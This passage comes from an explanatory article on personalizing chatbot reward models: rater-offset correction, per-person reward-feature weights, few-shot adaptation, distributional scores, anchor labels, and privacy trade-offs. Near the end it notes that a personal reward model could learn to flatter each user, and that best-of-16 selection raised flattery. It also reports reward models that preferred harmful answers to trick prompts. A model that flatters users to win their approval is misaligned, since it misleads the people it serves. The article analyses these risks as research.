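The correction matters when training depends on the values of the scores. A developer who builds pairs from different people's ratings could subtract each rater's offset first, so that a response doesn't lose just because a strict rater scored it. The training loss also depends on the gap between two scores. On held-out pairs, PEBS lowered this loss by 5.7% on average but hardly changed it for the typical pair. Raj attributes the gain to participants with unusual offsets. But an offset cancels when the same person scores both responses, so these participants' slopes must have produced the gain.

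In another experiment, Raj relabeled preference pairs with the corrected scores and trained new language models on them. Accuracy on unseen participants' choices rose by 8.8 percentage points with one base model and 12.9 with another. However, if one person judged both responses, the correction doesn't change which response scores higher. The gain may therefore come from replacing noisy human choices with the reward model's more consistent labels, which requires no rater information.

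In one test, PEBS increased prediction error by 171% with Llama-3-8B and 110% with Yi-1.5-34B, but reduced it by 42% with Phi-3-medium. The "raters" in this test were five scoring qualities, such as coherence and verbosity, rather than people. Llama-3-8B and Yi-1.5-34B both produced an unusually narrow range of scores, which makes a slope hard to estimate and may explain the increased error. On PRISM and PluriHarms, where the raters were people, PEBS reduced error with all three base models that Raj tried, although it made predictions worse for 28.1% of PRISM participants.

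### Giving each person their own weights

PEBS does nothing for Farah, whose dislike of lists changes her votes. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, represent such differences directly. Their reward model outputs several numbers for each response, called reward features, and each rater j has a weight for each one:

r_j(x, y) = w_j1 · φ₁(x, y) + w_j2 · φ₂(x, y) + …

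Training adjusts the features and the raters' weights together to predict each rater's choices. Raters don't have to explain their choices, and nobody has to name the features.

In an example with two features, length and list formatting, response A has values of 2 and 0, and response B has values of 1 and 1.

| | Weight on length | Weight on lists | Score of A | Score of B | Chance of picking A |
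|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 1.0 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 69% |
| Emil | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 33% |
| Farah | 0.3 | −0.8 | 0.6 | −0.5 | 75% |

A pooled model has to predict the same probability for all three, about 59%.

When Noor joins, the features stay fixed and the developer estimates only her two weights. Estimating them is the single-rater logistic regression described earlier, with learned features instead of measured ones. If she picks A, she probably gives length more weight than lists, but we can't tell whether she likes long answers or dislikes lists. A pair that differs only in length would help show which.

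Real learned features may not correspond to anything as clear as length. If we replaced the two features with their sum and difference and adjusted everyone's weights to match, every prediction would stay the same. A developer may therefore predict Noor's choices well without being able to say what she likes.

Barreto and colleagues tested the reward-feature model on simulated raters, who chose between responses by weighting four qualities, such as honesty and helpfulness. When the 120 training raters included groups with opposite tastes, a pooled reward model did no better than guessing, but the reward-feature model still learned useful features and could adapt to new raters. Given ten judgments from each of three new raters, it predicted the choices of two raters better than Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o did, and those of the third about as well. Personal weights added little when the training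 raters mostly agreed with a new rater.

The researchers also had the model choose among up to 40 responses after 30 judgments from a new rater. For one simulated rater, its choice was better than the pooled model's 66% of the time, ignoring ties. Real people would probably need to give more judgments, because each simulated rater always chose the response with the higher weighted sum. In Community Alignment, by contrast, accurately estimating a person's weight for prose alone would take about 91 comparisons.

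### Adapting only low-risk features

Personal weights can also encode a rater's preference for flattery or for one side in politics. Movva and colleagues avoided this by deciding in advance which features to personalize. They estimated common weights from the less active half of the annotators in Community Alignment. For each more active annotator, they then re-estimated only the weight for prose over lists, starting from the common value.

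The gain was small, at most 1.1% in AUC after 16 conversations, but the developer knows exactly what the personalization changes. Farah would get fewer lists, and her political opinions would not affect what the chatbot tells her about taxes. Movva and colleagues acknowledge that less restricted methods may predict choices better.

### Learning from a few judgments

Several 2026 methods aim to learn more from the few judgments each person gives. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a weighted sum of two learned scores. It trains the starting weights so that a brief adjustment works well for as many people as possible, with extra emphasis on people whose choices are hard to predict.

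On PRISM, the pooled model predicted 64.4% of choices correctly, and none of the five earlier personalization methods tested did better. The new method reached 65.3% with a newer pretrained reward model and 64.9% with the older one, which the pooled model apparently used, so part of the gain came from the newer reward model. On OpenAI's comparisons of Reddit summaries, with 100 judgments per training rater, the pooled model reached 67.8% and the new method reached 68.8% or 69.6%, depending on the pretrained model.

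Small gains are unsurprising when *EXACT* (2026) counts only about 19.5 comparisons per PRISM participant. The shortage of data could also explain why the method of Cai and colleagues was right only about 38% of the time for the tenth of participants it predicted worst, less often than random guessing. If everyone had ten test comparisons and the model had a 65% chance of being right on each, chance alone would reduce its accuracy for the worst-predicted tenth to about 37%.

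Another common approach puts a person's past choices in the model's prompt. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in these histories so that each described a person with the opposite tastes. The models still made the same prediction in about 86% of the cases they had originally got right. The models did use the histories, since they were much more accurate on the training data with them than without them. But they may have learned to identify people by the questions those people asked rather than by the responses they chose.

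An alternative method uses each past choice to slightly adjust the model's weights, raising the scores of responses like the chosen one and lowering those of responses like the rejected one. It beat earlier methods by up to 5.85 percentage points on benchmarks with constructed users. Constructed users can have much more consistent tastes than real people, so the gain may be smaller in practice.

*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write a description of each person and a matching scoring guide. The system can also average the scores from several guides with scores based on similar people. It improved on earlier methods by an average of 2.31%, and combining the scores this way added about 3%. In Raj's comparison on held-out PRISM conversations, P-GenRM reduced the error in predicting ratings by 8.13%, compared with 5.88% for PEBS. Using scores based on similar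 people may explain the difference, although P-GenRM also needs far more computation.

A new user's weights are uncertain under any method, so *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) infers a distribution over each person's weights from a few examples.

### Reporting disagreement

A chatbot often knows nothing about the person it is serving, and then personal weights can't help. The reward model can still report that people disagree about a response. In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed reward models that output a distribution of scores. One version gives each response a mean, m, and a standard deviation, s, and predicts choices with

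P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (m_A − m_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²) )

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. Another version assigns a probability to each of several fixed scores.

A cautious developer can then rank responses by a low percentile instead of the mean. Suppose response A has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, while B has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A has the higher mean, but its first percentile is about −2.7 and B's is about 0.3, so a cautious developer would choose B.

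The researchers tried this on the trick prompts described earlier. An ordinary pooled model preferred the harmful answer 25.1% of the time, while the model with fixed scores did so 13.4% of the time when they used its first percentile. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66.2%, against 68.2% for the ordinary model. The reduction in harmful choices came from using the first percentile, because the same model preferred the harmful answer 32.1% of the time when they used its mean.

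Cautious scoring avoids responses that some people would hate, but it can also leave out something a minority needs. In the college example, the Pell Grant information has a positive average value, but its first percentile is −1, so cautious scoring would leave it out, just as pooling does.

### Anchor labels

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) addresses a weakness of the version with a mean m and a standard deviation s. If we multiply every m and every s by three, the predicted probabilities don't change, so we can't tell from comparisons alone how large the spread is.

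The researchers add two anchor labels for each response, which record whether it clears a low bar and a high bar for quality. Suppose the bars are at 0 and 1. If 84% of raters think a response clears the low bar and 50% think it clears the high one, the bell curve that fits has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If only 69% think it clears the low bar and 50% still think it clears the high one, the mean is again 1 but the standard deviation is 2. In general, if z is the point on the standard bell curve that corresponds to each percentage,

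s = (high bar − low bar) / (z_low − z_high) and m = low bar + s · z_low

Fang and colleagues tested the method on four datasets with split votes. On MultiPref, anchors from one AI judge raised accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, from 71.7% for an ordinary model to 80.4%. On a second benchmark, based on human preferences, accuracy fell from 59.3% to 58.2%. The results on the other datasets were more favorable, and half the anchor labels worked nearly as well as the full set.

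Solving the scale problem can't explain all of the improvement on RewardBench, because multiplying every mean and standard deviation by three doesn't change how responses rank, even when they are ranked by a low percentile. The anchors also train the reward model on a strong AI model's judgments of quality, which may account for much of the gain.

The anchors in these experiments came from other reward models and AI judges, not from the raters. Each response got a single outside score, which contains no information about how much people disagree. The estimated spread may therefore partly reflect how hard the outside score is to predict. Asking several raters whether each response clears the bars would be better, but differences in severity would affect the answers again, because a strict rater will say "no" more often. Developers would need overlapping assignments to correct for that.

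### Which differences to correct

As the example of Ben and Chloe showed, votes alone can't tell a developer which stable differences to remove and which to represent. Reasonable defaults might look like this:

| Tendency | What to do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Marking everything low | Remove it | It doesn't show which response is better |
| Favoring the response shown first | Remove it | The order is arbitrary |
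| Preferring a confident wrong answer | Remove it | The question has a right answer |
| Preferring prose to lists | Represent it | It mainly affects the person who gets the answer |
| Wanting religious comfort in grief | Represent it for users who want it, otherwise signal it | People reasonably differ, and a wrong guess could hurt |
| Voting for harmful instructions | Overrule it | Other people could be harmed |

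When Movva and colleagues reversed Chatbot Arena votes against refusals, they overruled the voters and decided what a chatbot should do. Barreto and colleagues make a similar exception to personalization, saying that developers should constrain the features or the weights to respect ethical norms and scientific consensus.

Ben's preference for long answers is harder to classify, because his choices don't reveal the reason for it. One option is to ask him. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) converts a model's guesses about a person into plain statements. After each choice, the person sees what the model would infer from it and can remove or change the inference. If Ben saw that the model had inferred that he prefers long answers, he could confirm or delete that inference.

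The researchers tested this with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing movies. Participants' edits made the model better at predicting their later choices, and they preferred the edited profiles. The researchers did not test whether people can correct a model's account of what they want from a chatbot. That may be harder, since the method's named preferences captured only 6% of the variation between chatbot responses, compared with 14% to 17% in the other domains. People may also approve of a habit without knowing why they have it.

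### Objections to using rater information

Shrinkage may be unfair to unusual raters, especially those with few judgments. If a rater is truly 30 points strict and has given six ratings, PEBS will on average estimate them to be about 17 points strict. These raters may come disproportionately from groups underrepresented in the dataset, so Raj recommends checking the effect on minority raters when unusual views matter. Pooling is the most extreme form of shrinkage because it ignores individual differences altogether, so collecting more judgments from unusual raters would help them more than going back to pooling.

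Cai and colleagues give extra weight to people whose preferences are hard to predict, but in their tests this raised accuracy for the worst-predicted tenth of participants by less than one percentage point. The method also can't easily distinguish a person with rare tastes from one who answers carelessly.

Privacy is a more serious concern for chatbot users than for paid raters. Barreto and colleagues need only an arbitrary ID number for each rater, not a name. But if Chloe's profile has a large weight on religious comfort, anyone who links it to her learns something about her beliefs. To reduce this risk, a company could learn personal weights on the user's device, which is feasible when there are few weights, and train the shared features on data from paid raters who had agreed to this use.

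A personal reward model could also learn to flatter each user as much as that user likes. In the earlier illustration based on HUMAINE, choosing the best of 16 responses raised flattery by 0.74 standard deviations. For a user who gives flattery twice the average weight, the increase would be about 1.2. Restricting personalization to formatting prevents this but makes the model somewhat less accurate. Letting users inspect their profiles would help only those who don't want flattery. For users who do want it, the developer has to decide whether to give them what they choose.

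### Inexpensive changes to data collection

All of these methods require the developer to know which judgments came from the same person. Companies usually have this information already and only need to keep it, replacing each name with a random code. According to *PEARL* (2026), PRISM is the only public dataset that combines lasting user identifiers, stated preferences, numerical ratings and several responses to each prompt.

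The rest mostly requires assigning work differently. Suppose 100 raters each make 100 comparisons. The developer could have all of them judge the same 20 pairs, chosen to vary in length, formatting and flattery. Each rater would also judge ten of their own pairs again a few weeks later, with the responses in the opposite order. That leaves 70% of the comparisons for new pairs that no other rater judges.

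The 20 shared pairs would get 100 votes each, enough to estimate how a pair divides raters to within about five percentage points. The repeats would provide 1,000 checks of whether raters make the same choice again, so the rate for the whole pool would have a standard error of about 1.5 points. For a single rater, ten repeats leave a standard error of about 14 points, which is too large to justify dismissing anyone based on their repeats.
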